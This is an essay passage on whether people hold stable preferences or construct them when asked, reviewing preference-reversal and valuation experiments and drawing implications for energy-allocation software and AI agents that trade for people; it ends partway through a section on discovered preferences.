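# Constructed preferences and automated allocation: how reliably a system can infer what people want

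## What a system must know about people to allocate for them

An allocation determines who gets what, such as which pupil goes to which school, which nurse works on Sunday, or how much electricity each home draws at six in the evening. People have long made these decisions by haggling, queuing, voting or giving orders, but software now makes many of them using an estimate of what each person wants. How good that estimate can be depends partly on whether people already have preferences when they are asked, which economists and psychologists have long disagreed about. Economic theory usually assumes that they do, and that they pick whatever they rank highest. In *The construction of preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic described a rival view that had grown out of two decades of experiments. In this view, people often construct their preferences while answering, so equivalent ways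 of asking produce different answers. If so, a system that asks in one way and allocates in another may be relying on a preference that people formed only in response to its question.

### Orderings, rates and ways of asking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison, such as preferring tea to coffee. A *preference ordering* ranks a whole set of options and is both complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Few people have complete orderings over many things, and mostly they don't need them. A person who knows she wants tea doesn't need to rank the other drinks, but whoever is handing out the drinks needs her ranking in case the tea runs out.

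A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, such as 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water. The numbers 300, 20 and 1 describe the same ordering, so nobody can tell from either set how much better tea is than coffee.

A *tradeoff rate*, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution, is how much of one good a person would give up for more of another. Someone who would pay at most £2 for one more degree of warmth this evening has a rate of £2 per degree. If her utility *u* depends on warmth *w* and money *m*, the rate is ∂u/∂w divided by ∂u/∂m, the utility of a little more warmth divided by the utility of a little more money. Replacing the utility numbers with others that keep the same order multiplies both derivatives by the same factor, so the rate does not change. The rate does change with circumstances. Most people value the step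 from 14 to 15 degrees more than the step from 21 to 22, so a rate learned in one situation may be badly wrong in another.

A system can look for such a rate in a person's stated or revealed preferences. A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants, as when a householder writes "keep us warm but watch the bill". A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from her choices, as when the same householder turns the thermostat down after a price rise. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares the two for AI agents. Participants write a prompt describing their preferences to an agent that will later choose between lotteries for them. The natural comparison is an agent that has only their past choices to go on.

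An *elicitation procedure* is a way of obtaining a preference, such as a choice, a price, a ranking, a rating or a conversation. *Procedure invariance* requires equivalent procedures to give the same ordering of options. For example, someone who chooses a warm evening over £3 in cash should also price the warm evening at £3 or more. Slovic compares this with weighing, where two different instruments, a pan balance and a sliding scale, show the same object to be heavier. If equivalent procedures give different orderings, no single utility function can represent what a person prefers. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from experiments on "preference reversals", in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

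### Why a list of likes is not enough

A household may want its electric car charged, its rooms warm and its bill low. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) models a car charger that draws 7.4 kilowatts for six hours, or 44.4 kilowatt-hours in total, on a British tariff whose price changes every half hour. If, for illustration, electricity cost 30p per kilowatt-hour from six in the evening and 10p from midnight, charging at six would cost £13.32 and have the car ready by midnight. Waiting until midnight would cost £4.44 and have it ready by six in the morning. The household would have to decide whether having the car ready six hours earlier is worth £8.88.

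A household's list of likes can't settle whether to pay more to charge the car earlier, because everything at stake is already on the list. Ranking the likes doesn't help either. If "car first" means that the car always takes priority, the household will pay any sum for any gain in readiness, which hardly anyone intends. If charging earlier costs between £5 and £12 more, a family that values it at £5 should wait and one that values it at £12 should not, even if both listed the same wants in the same order.

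Heating is harder still, because the rate at which a household would trade money for warmth changes. *EcoNet* (2025), a small model of one household in one room, makes temperature preferences depend on the tariff and on whether anyone is likely to be in, since warming an empty room is worth very little.

A system can get round the problem by replacing the rate with a rule. The benchmark that Jonah and colleagues use minimises the day's electricity cost subject to constraints, such as a time by which the car must be ready. But a deadline implies an extreme tradeoff rate, as if the person would pay any amount to have the car ready by seven and nothing to have it ready by six. People sometimes mean that, but sometimes a person who said "ready by seven" would have taken the bus to save £9.

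To allocate between two households, a system must know the rate at which each would trade one good for another, because a list of what they like isn't enough to decide who gets what. Suppose the local line can carry only enough extra power to warm one of two homes by one more degree, and both families like warmth and money. If the first would give up £2 for the degree and the second only 50p, the power should go to the first, which can pay the second £1 and leave both better off. If the rates were reversed, the power should go to the second, even though both families would still like the same things.

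Engineers have built a system of roughly this sort. Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007), in *Pacific Northwest GridWise Testbed Demonstration Projects*, report a field trial with 112 homes in Washington State and Oregon, some of which bid for power through their thermostats in a market that cleared centrally every five minutes. The occupants did not write bids. They chose a temperature and picked a comfort setting by its name, and the software did the rest with parameters they never saw. For cooling a room that is warmer than the occupant wants, the rule was:

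bid = average price + (room temperature − wanted temperature) × *k*σ / (upper limit − wanted temperature)

σ is the standard deviation of the price over the previous day, and the comfort setting fixes both *k* and the upper limit. If the average price is 75 dollars per megawatt-hour, σ is 25 dollars, *k* is 2 and the limit is four degrees above the wanted temperature, each degree of discomfort adds 12.50 dollars to the bid. If *k* is 1, each degree adds 6.25 dollars. The last fraction in the formula is a tradeoff rate between comfort and money, derived from a label on a menu. *Transactive Control and Coordination of Demand and Distributed Energy Resources* (Pratt, 2016) shows the same translation from a slider running from "more comfort" to "more savings", after which the utility adds up all the customers' bids into a demand curve.

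Several participants objected when their heating used cheap power to warm the house above the set temperature in the middle of a winter night. They had picked settings that allowed pre-heating, but Hammerstrom and colleagues say that residents did not understand those settings well. The complaints may therefore reflect confusing settings as much as the lack of a preference. In either case, the software bought power for the occupants on terms they did not recognise as their own.

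Newer systems let people say what they want in ordinary sentences. *Energy Vision--Language--Action* (2026) explains that conventional home energy systems require setpoints, numerical weights or rules, and that residents do not describe their aims that way. Ordinary sentences are more convenient, but when a resident has said only that she cares about both comfort and cost, somebody or something must still supply the rate at which to trade one for the other.

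### Four kinds of system

Some platforms assign people from rankings. In school choice, each family lists schools in order, and a rule called an allocation mechanism turns the lists into assignments. A list doesn't show how strongly a family prefers one school to another, so a family that likes its second choice nearly as much as its first looks the same as one for whom the second choice would be a disaster. Families must also rank schools their children have never attended. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* simulates a more ambitious platform, in which customers describe their needs either on an intake questionnaire or in free text that an AI agent interprets, and tests when central matching based on these descriptions beats ordinary search. The simulated customers have preferences from the outset, represented as vectors of numbers. This is a reasonable way to study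 matching, but it assumes that people have preferences before they are asked about them, which Slovic doubts.

*Recommenders that act on behaviour.* A video service uses what a person has clicked, watched and skipped to decide what to show her. It allocates her attention among videos, and audiences among the people who make them. It doesn't need to ask her anything, because its evidence consists of her choices among options that the service itself selected.

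*Personal agents that trade.* These are AI systems that choose, bid or bargain on behalf of one person. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. The agents then struck 186 deals with one another, worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, without asking their owners for approval. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic treats this as an uncannily accurate model of his tastes. The agent was right about what he liked, but it got the tradeoff rate wrong, because a second snowboard is worth much less to him than the first.

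Some writers want such agents to do far more. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines agents that bargain over noise, traffic and pollution across a whole economy. The name honours Ronald Coase, the economist who argued that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap. Krier's agents would have very fine-grained rates, down to an owner's willingness to pay a fraction of a cent more for clean electricity, but only off-peak. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, likewise pictures agents that continuously align themselves to our preferences and negotiate for us.

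A central planner collects or estimates everyone's preferences and computes the whole allocation at once, whether for a hospital's rota or a nation's output. It needs more tradeoff rates than any other system. Suppose two people both hold some bread and some fuel, and one would give up more bread for a litre of fuel than the other would accept for it. Both would gain by swapping, so a plan that leaves them with those holdings is wasteful. An efficient plan therefore has to equalise rates across everyone who holds both goods. It also has to use the rates people would have under the plan, when their holdings may be very different from now. Krier offers his agents as an alternative because he thinks a planner cannot gather what only individuals know (the "knowledge problem"), but the agents need tradeoff rates too.

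### Three pictures of preference

There are three common accounts of where these rates are before anyone asks about them. They predict different results when someone asks the same person the same question in two different ways.

On the *retrieved* view, people store their preferences in memory and look them up when asked. Slovic borrows a comparison from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, in which people know what they prefer as they know the multiplication table. If someone chooses between options on Monday and puts a price on each on Tuesday, the answers should agree except for random errors.

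On the *discovered* view, a person has a stable preference but has to learn it through experience. The economist Charles Plott named this view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). *Preference Discovery* builds it into standard economic theory and derives that people's choices will, for the most part, eventually look consistent. Early on, the choice and the price may disagree, especially for unfamiliar goods. With practice and feedback, they should converge on the same rate whichever question came first.

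On the *constructed* picture, the person forms the preference while answering. Choice and price should then disagree in a direction that an experimenter can predict from the procedure, and there may be no earlier fact about which answer is right. Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He says that people do not read these preferences off a "master list". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the same view to the human judgements that companies use to train AI models. It adds an idea from the study of political opinion, that a person holds many considerations and draws on whichever are salient at the time. If so, her answers may vary even when the question stays the same.

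A person might have a definite preference but report it with a bias that depends on the question. If someone chooses one option but puts a higher price on another, that single gap cannot show whether they reported an existing preference with bias or constructed one while answering. Distinguishing the two requires further evidence, such as whether the gap shrinks with experience.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction among incomplete preferences. A person can fill some gaps in only one way, by reflecting or learning more, which fits the idea that preferences are discovered. She could fill others in several ways, which fits the idea that preferences are constructed. Robert Nozick wrote of deciding that "the process not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them." She may be unable to fill some gaps at all. For example, a person asked to choose between losing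 the pyramids and losing the giant panda may have no rate at which she would trade one for the other, however the question is asked.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case against relying on inferred preferences runs as follows.

1. To allocate well, a system needs people's tradeoff rates for options they have not yet faced.
2. People often lack these rates until they face the options.
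3. The rates they then form depend on the elicitation procedure.
4. The system infers under one procedure and acts under another.

Therefore, the system's inferences are unreliable where it matters.

Someone who holds the retrieved picture will reject premise 2. Someone who holds the discovered picture can grant that people do not yet know their rates, but will say that premise 3 is true only until they gain experience. Premise 1 can be challenged on different grounds, since an allocator sometimes needs only a rough ranking or a firm deadline.

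Premise 4 is about engineering, and it holds for some systems and fails for others. A shop that posts a price and sells at that price learns and acts under one procedure. The thermostats in Washington State learned from a named setting and acted through a stream of bids, and the agents at Anthropic learned from an interview and acted in a sale. *EnergyBridge* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a four-question questionnaire and then proposes whole schedules for heating, car charging and appliances, which household members accept, revise or reject. In tests, simulated households accepted 77.1% of the proposals, but only 37.1% when a generic explanation replaced the personalised one and the physical plan stayed the same. Language models played the households, and the 584 people against whom Wu and colleagues checked the simulator's acceptance rates were also playing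 assigned roles, so the drop illustrates premise 3 but is not yet evidence for it.

The qualification "where it matters" is also important, because answers can differ widely without changing the decision. In the car example, an early charge is worthwhile only if its value exceeds £8.88. If one way of asking puts that value at £2 and another puts it at £5, the car should wait in either case. If they put it at £5 and £12, when the car is charged depends on which way of asking was used.

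## Evidence that the way of asking changes the answer

Much of the evidence that equivalent questions get different answers comes from experiments with bets. An experimenter can describe a bet completely in one line and calculate what it pays on average, so nothing hidden about the bet can explain an odd answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, looked for pairs of bets where people would choose one but put a higher price on the other.

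### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The first pair in the paper consisted of a "P bet", with a high probability of winning, and a "$ bet", with a large prize:

- P bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- $ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

A bet's expected value is its average payout, found by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The P bet's expected value is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the $ bet's is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. A cautious person might reasonably prefer the P bet and a bolder one the $ bet. But if procedure invariance holds, neither should choose one bet and put a higher price on the other.

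In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. They chose the P bet about half the time but put the higher price on the $ bet in 88% of cases. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the $ bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite pattern, choosing the $ bet but pricing the P bet higher, was rare, and 83% of the students never showed it.

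The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). When they chose the P bet, the average rating was 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they did not, so those who reversed were not simply torn between two equally good bets.

Carelessness would also produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what it would look like. Suppose a student truly prefers the P bet with probability *p*, whichever task he is doing, and has a fixed chance of slipping when he chooses and another when he prices. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the P bet comes out ahead in both tasks and *d* the share in which the $ bet does. Let *b* be the share in which he chooses the P bet but prices the $ bet higher, and *c* the share with the opposite reversal. The chances of slipping then cancel out, leaving:

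*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*)

In the first experiment, *a* was 0.085, *b* 0.425, *c* 0.031 and *d* 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. No value of *p* fits, because *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25. The closest is *p* = 0.5, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but one was nearly fourteen times as common as the other. The calculation assumes that a student is equally likely to make a mistake whichever bet he prefers. Some later models of random error drop that assumption, so this test alone does not rule them out.

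Those students did not play for money, but 14 students in another experiment did, one at a time, after long instructions and practice. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before they gave the last. To get honest prices, the experimenter used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. The student names a selling price, and a roulette wheel then produces a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise he plays it. He does best by naming what the bet is worth to him. If it is worth 400 points, he would miss an offer of 450 by asking for 500, and he might have to sell for 350 by asking for 300. Even so, six of the 14 reversed every time they had chosen a P bet, and five more did so sometimes.

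A transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released shows how stable such a contradiction can be. Asked three times, one student always chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points. Yet he priced the near-certain bet at 400 points each time, and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. Economists call the way to exploit anyone willing to trade at those prices a money pump. The experimenter sells him the risky bet for 550 points, swaps it for the safe one, which he prefers, and buys that back for 400. He has then lost 150 points and holds no bet, so the same trades can be repeated.

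Interviewers then pressed 11 of the students to resolve the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how the money pump worked. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt. One student said his view of the $ bet had changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something", which is close to what we would expect if preferences are constructed.

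Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same among more experienced gamblers, the patrons of a Las Vegas casino. In one pair of bets, the first gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24. The second gave two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten chances in 12 of losing 5. Each bet pays nine chips on average. Slovic reports that the players chose the two bets about equally often, and that 87% of those who chose the first put a higher price on the second.

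### Economists try to remove the effect

The result threatened a good deal of economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen objections and possible flaws. For example, participants might have had too little money at stake, been bargaining when they named a selling price, or had no way to say that they were indifferent. They might also have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted even though Grether and Plott designed their experiments to deal with the objections and economists ran the sessions.

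According to Slovic, another group of economists then raised the face value of the prizes and still found a substantial proportion of reversals. One experimenter put the money on the desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. His participants reversed somewhat less often than Grether and Plott's, but often enough that he conceded the effect was real. Experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That result is much less relevant to someone choosing a school or a surgical treatment once than to people who trade the same thing every day.

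### Circular preferences or inconsistent prices

A reversal can arise in two ways, and only the second violates procedure invariance. A person's preferences may run in a circle, in which case she may be reporting them accurately. Or her choices may reflect an orderly set of preferences that the prices she puts on the bets do not match.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two in 1990 by adding a cash option. Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $7. The experimenter picks an amount between those prices, say $5, and asks her to choose between the cash and each bet in turn.

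If she takes the $ bet over $5, and $5 over the P bet, her choices are circular, since she also took the P bet over the $ bet. If she takes $5 over the $ bet, she has overpriced the $ bet, because she said she would not sell it for less than $7. If she takes the P bet over $5, she has underpriced the P bet.

Slovic reports that people reversed their preferences 40 to 50% of the time, and that only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

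Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, give two reasons for caution about these shares. The experiment paid participants according to which bet they had priced higher, so they had no reason to get the amounts right, and measuring "overpricing" depends on those amounts. It also used a few preset sums of cash, and someone whose choices are circular at $5.50 may look consistent at $5.

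Their own experiment avoided both problems by asking the same people many more questions. The 184 participants chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12, with other questions in between. They also chose between each bet and every whole-pound sum from £4 to £11, four times each. Someone who usually takes the bet over £6, but usually takes £8 over the bet, values it at about £7, so the experimenters could infer her valuation without asking her to name a price. Each participant also valued each bet directly, four times, by moving a slider. Loomes and Pogrebna avoided the words "price", "buy" and "sell" so that this task would resemble the choices as closely as possible.

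With values inferred from choices, only 13 of the 184 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. With the same people's direct valuations, 118 reversed, 117 of them in the usual direction. Eighty-five people valued the riskier bet at more than £12, yet on all eight occasions turned it down for a bet that could not pay more than £12.

Choices agreed well with other choices. This fits the view that people retrieve existing preferences, which choices reveal and the slider distorts. But choosing is itself an elicitation procedure, and the agreement shows only that it gives consistent results. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman cautioned that "overpricing" did not imply that the choice was right and the price wrong.

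Participants' slider answers also varied. Only 16 of the 184 gave the same value all four times for both bets. For the typical participant, the standard deviation of the four values was 58p for the safer bet and £2.89 for the riskier one. Participants do not seem to have had a precise price in mind for the riskier bet. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to a combination of the way people respond and randomness in their choices.

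### How a question changes the weights

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards. Someone pricing the $ bet starts at $16, knows this is too much, and comes down, but not far enough. Someone pricing the P bet starts at $4 and hardly needs to adjust. When choosing, people have no such starting point, and they can compare the bets feature by feature. One student defended his price for a $ bet by saying it was less than half the prize. When reminded that he had only 7 chances in 36 of winning, he admitted that he had not been thinking about the odds when he set the price, although he had looked at them when choosing.

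A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more students priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize was almost unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The more the $ bet could lose compared with the P bet, the more students chose the P bet (0.82), but losses made no difference to the relative prices. The students therefore used different information for each task.

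In the second experiment, students were asked for the most they would pay for a bet rather than the least they would accept to sell it, and they reversed less often. The average selling price of a $ bet in the first experiment was $3.56 above its expected value, while the average buying price in the second was 4 cents below. The bets differed too, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But both questions are ordinary ways of asking what something is worth, and a system designer could easily pick either.

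Slovic and others later generalized the idea into a hypothesis called *scale compatibility*, which holds that an attribute gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. If the answer has to be in dollars, people can use a dollar prize directly but have to translate a probability first, which takes effort and introduces error. The question also draws their attention to the money. One study that tracked what people looked at on a screen found that those who reversed their preferences spent more of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

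If compatibility causes reversals, they should be less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic reports that the rate fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. That is a large drop, but many reversals remained, so compatibility evidently isn't the only cause.

The effect also appears when no risk is involved. In another experiment, people considered $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. When they chose between the two, 74% took the earlier payment. When they named the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each, 75% put a higher price on the later one. If a person discounts future money at a constant annual rate, the two payments are equally good at a rate of about 13.6%, because $1,600 growing at that rate for three and a half years becomes $2,500. Most choices therefore implied a rate above 13.6%,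 while most pairs of prices implied a lower one. A pension adviser who estimated clients' patience from their choices would give many of them different advice from an adviser who used their prices.

Compatibility makes money weigh too heavily when people name prices, and a second mechanism affects choices. In experiments Slovic published in 1975, people adjusted pairs of options until the two were equally good. One pair might be a faster typist and a more accurate one. In a later session, they chose between the options they had made equal. They should have chosen more or less at random, but they tended to pick whichever was better on the more important attribute, such as the more accurate typist.

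Tversky, Sattath and Slovic built a theory on this result in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). People give more weight to the main attribute when they choose between two options than when they match them, which means filling in a missing number to make the options equal. They called this the *prominence effect*. In one problem, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing, such as the $55 million cost of the more expensive programme, and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. An answer of $30 million implies that the person would prefer the cheaper programme when the other costs $55 million. By this measure, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

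The theory is easiest to see as a formula. Suppose that a person values a programme at

value = *s* × (casualties prevented) − *m* × (cost)

Her tradeoff rate is then *s*/*m*, the amount of money she would spend to prevent one more casualty. In ordinary economic theory, *s* and *m* depend only on the person, but in contingent weighting they also depend on the task, and *s*/*m* is higher when she chooses than when she matches. If, for example, the safer programme cost $40 million more and prevented 80 more casualties, choosing it would imply a rate of at least $500,000 per casualty. In the experiment, most people who chose had rates above the corresponding threshold, and nearly all who matched had rates below it. A government would need to know which method to trust before it could use either answer.

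Slovic thinks that choosing encourages people to look for a good reason, such as "it saves more lives", which is easy to find and defend. That reason also lets them choose without deciding what a life is worth, whereas matching requires them to put a number on it.

In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed *query theory*, an account of how people use memory to value things. According to the theory, a person asks herself questions one at a time, such as "why would I want this?" and "why would I not?". The first question brings up more reasons, partly because answering it makes answers to the next one harder to recall. The task determines which question comes first. Sellers tend to begin with reasons for keeping an object and buyers with reasons for keeping their money, which would help explain why sellers ask for more than buyers offer.

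Johnson and his colleagues checked this by having people list their thoughts as they decided. They scored each list from −1 (every thought that lowered the value came first) to 1 (every thought that raised it came first). Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers told people to consider the questions in the opposite order, the gap between selling and buying prices shrank or disappeared. This is better evidence than the lists alone, since people might have settled on a price and then thought of reasons to justify it. The theory applies less to bets, because people pricing a bet have the odds and prizes in front of them and don't need to recall anything.

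Slovic's general account of constructed preference draws on several of these mechanisms. When people face an important and unfamiliar choice, they use whatever strategy makes it manageable. They may start from a convenient number and adjust it, rely on the main attribute, ignore whatever the options have in common, or redescribe the problem until one option looks better in every way. Their strategy depends on the question, the time available and how complicated the options are. Slovic quotes a baseball umpire in an old joke, who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them", to illustrate the view that people often form a preference only when asked for one.

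Reversals support premise 3 directly, because they show that the rates people express depend on the elicitation procedure. They support premise 2 less directly, since biased reporting of a definite rate could also produce them, so on their own they do not show that the third umpire is right. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's *Constructing Preferences* (2012) gives another reason to accept premise 2. It treats a preference as a comparison that takes into account everything relevant about the options. To form one, a person must work out what the alternatives are, what each would lead to and how likely that is, and then weigh it all up. People are unlikely to have already done this for options they had never considered.

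### Adding an option nobody should want

Even when everyone is asked to choose, the options offered can affect what they choose. Suppose a landlord offers two heating plans. One keeps a flat at 21 degrees for £60 a month and the other keeps it at 18 degrees for £40. He then adds a third, which keeps the flat at 20 degrees for £65. Nobody should want the new plan, since the first is warmer and cheaper. But adding it may lead more people to choose the first plan over the second.

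Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this *attraction effect* in 1982. It violates the principle of regularity, that adding an option to a menu cannot make people more likely to choose one that was already there. Someone who switches from the £40 plan to the £60 plan because of the useless third plan used to value three degrees at less than £20 a month and now values them at more, although she has learned nothing about heating. One explanation is again that people look for reasons. It's hard to say whether three degrees are worth £20, but easy to see that the £60 plan is better than the third.

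The effect has turned out to be narrower than its fame suggests. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it mainly when the options were described in numbers, as in the heating example. When people could see or taste the difference, it tended to disappear or reverse. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn failed to find it in most of their attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that it appears only when people notice that one option is worse than another and do not already strongly prefer one of the remaining two.

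That reply makes the effect less general, but it fits premise 2 rather well, since it implies that the people who can be swayed are those without a firm tradeoff rate. It also suggests that the effect is more likely on a site that compares energy tariffs in a table of numbers, which is much closer to the original experiments, than on a video service that shows people pictures.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

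In all of the experiments so far, people contradicted themselves. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) argues that even a person who never contradicts herself may not know what she wants. In six experiments, an irrelevant number could strongly influence what people said a familiar product or a simple experience was worth to them, and their later valuations then followed sensibly from the first.

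In the best-known experiment, business students looked at several products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They each wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then named the most they would pay for it, knowing that they might really have to buy. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered roughly two to three and a half times as much as those in the bottom fifth, depending on the product. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

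Suppose two students bid on wine, each starting from a number taken from their social security number. The student with the low number offers $20 for the first bottle, and the student with the high number offers $40. Both think the second bottle is half as good again, so they offer $30 and $60 for it. Each student's answers are consistent, and an economist could draw a smooth demand curve from them. She would correctly infer that both value the second bottle at one and a half times the first. But she would also conclude that one student cares twice as much about wine as the other, when the difference comes only from their social security numbers.

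The second mistake is the one that matters when a system allocates between people. A wine merchant choosing which bottle to recommend to a student needs only the ratio. But a market that sends scarce power to the highest-bidding household depends on the level of each household's bids, which an arbitrary starting number could have set. Asking more questions of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the answers would still agree with one another. Ariely and his colleagues say this pattern creates an "illusion of order".

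They conclude that demand curves estimated from market data need not show what consumers truly prefer. They go further in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, named after the boy in Mark Twain's novel who persuades his friends to pay for the chance to paint a fence. They argue that if people do not reliably know what they like, economists cannot assume that voluntary trade makes people better off.

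Later experiments give good reason to doubt that the effect is usually so large. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had only weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods or lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the original experiments, in which people say how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. They found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found no effect in a large experiment with a bottle of wine, where participants could see that the starting price was random. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect across many such studies.

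These results suggest that people have a rough price range in mind for a bottle of wine and that an irrelevant number sometimes moves them within it. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people will accept almost any price. The range will be narrow for things they buy every week and wider for things they have never bought. Similarly, in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, participants' valuations varied by pennies for one bet and by pounds for the other.

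Even if the effect is small, consistent answers do not show that people looked up a value in memory, because their answers would also be consistent if they had made up the first value and worked out the rest from it. Loomes and Pogrebna likewise found a good deal of regularity within choices and within valuations, although the choices and valuations disagreed with each other. A developer who tests a model of someone's preferences against more answers to the same kind of question can only learn whether that person answers that kind of question consistently.

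### Paying the same for more

The stakes are higher when governments and courts need a price for something nobody sells, such as a clean river. Economists have long used *contingent valuation*, a survey that describes an imaginary market and asks people what they would pay for an improvement, such as cleaner water. Slovic considers this an unfamiliar task for which people will not have a value ready.

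He and three colleagues tested the idea by asking people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, and to put a price on each. They expected people to choose the cleaner air, because they could give nobler reasons for it, but to put a higher price on the computer, because computers come with price tags. They found that 41% of respondents did both. A planner would therefore spend the money on cleaner air after asking these people to choose, but on computers after asking them for prices.

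A more basic test is whether people will pay more for more of a good thing. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. Different groups were given different numbers of birds that the nets would save. The largest number was a hundred times the smallest, but the average amount people said they would pay barely changed. Economists call this *insensitivity to scope*. The group given the smallest number was willing to pay roughly a hundred times as much per bird as the group given the largest, so their answers don't give a consistent tradeoff rate between money and birds.

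People's answers may still make sense as answers to a different question. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested that respondents are paying for the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and that they pay about the same for it however big the cause is. People may also picture a single bird covered in oil and pay according to how upset they feel, so the number of birds hardly affects the amount. Or they may care less about each additional bird once many are safe. That could explain part of the result, but their concern would have to drop extraordinarily fast to explain all of it.

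Defenders of the surveys blamed the bird study's design. Respondents saw both the number of birds the nets would save and the share of the population this represented, and all of the shares were so small that respondents might reasonably have treated them as much the same. In 1993 a panel of economists led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow published guidelines for the American government. The panel recommended interviewing people in person, reminding them of their budgets and of other things they could buy, and asking them to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost instead of naming a price. It also considered a survey unreliable if the answers did not respond adequately to the scope of the programme. Richard Carson, an economist who had worked on many such surveys, reviewed the evidence in 1997 and found that in most studies that tested for scope, people would pay more for a larger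 benefit.

Carson's review shows that people's valuations are not always completely insensitive to the amount on offer, so the bird study is a poor guide to what a careful survey would find. Critics, including Desvousges, have answered that the usual test is too easy. A survey passes as long as respondents give the larger amount a statistically significantly higher value, so one with enough respondents could pass even if they would pay just a few per cent more for ten times as many birds.

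It is also unclear whether a more careful survey helps people report a value they already had or gives them the information and time to form one. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic took the second view and thought that survey designers should accept it openly, working "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

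## When preferences are stable or learned

Many economists think people have settled preferences about most things that matter to them. On this view, experimenters get odd answers because they give people an unfamiliar task, an hour to do it and little chance to learn. If so, a system that waited until people had some experience could find tradeoff rates that did not depend on how the question was asked.

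### Learning what one wants

The best-known version of this view is Plott's *discovered preference hypothesis*. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, he argued that people come to understand what they want "through a process of reflection and practice", provided that enough is at stake. Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Plott limited psychology to explaining departures from rational choice.

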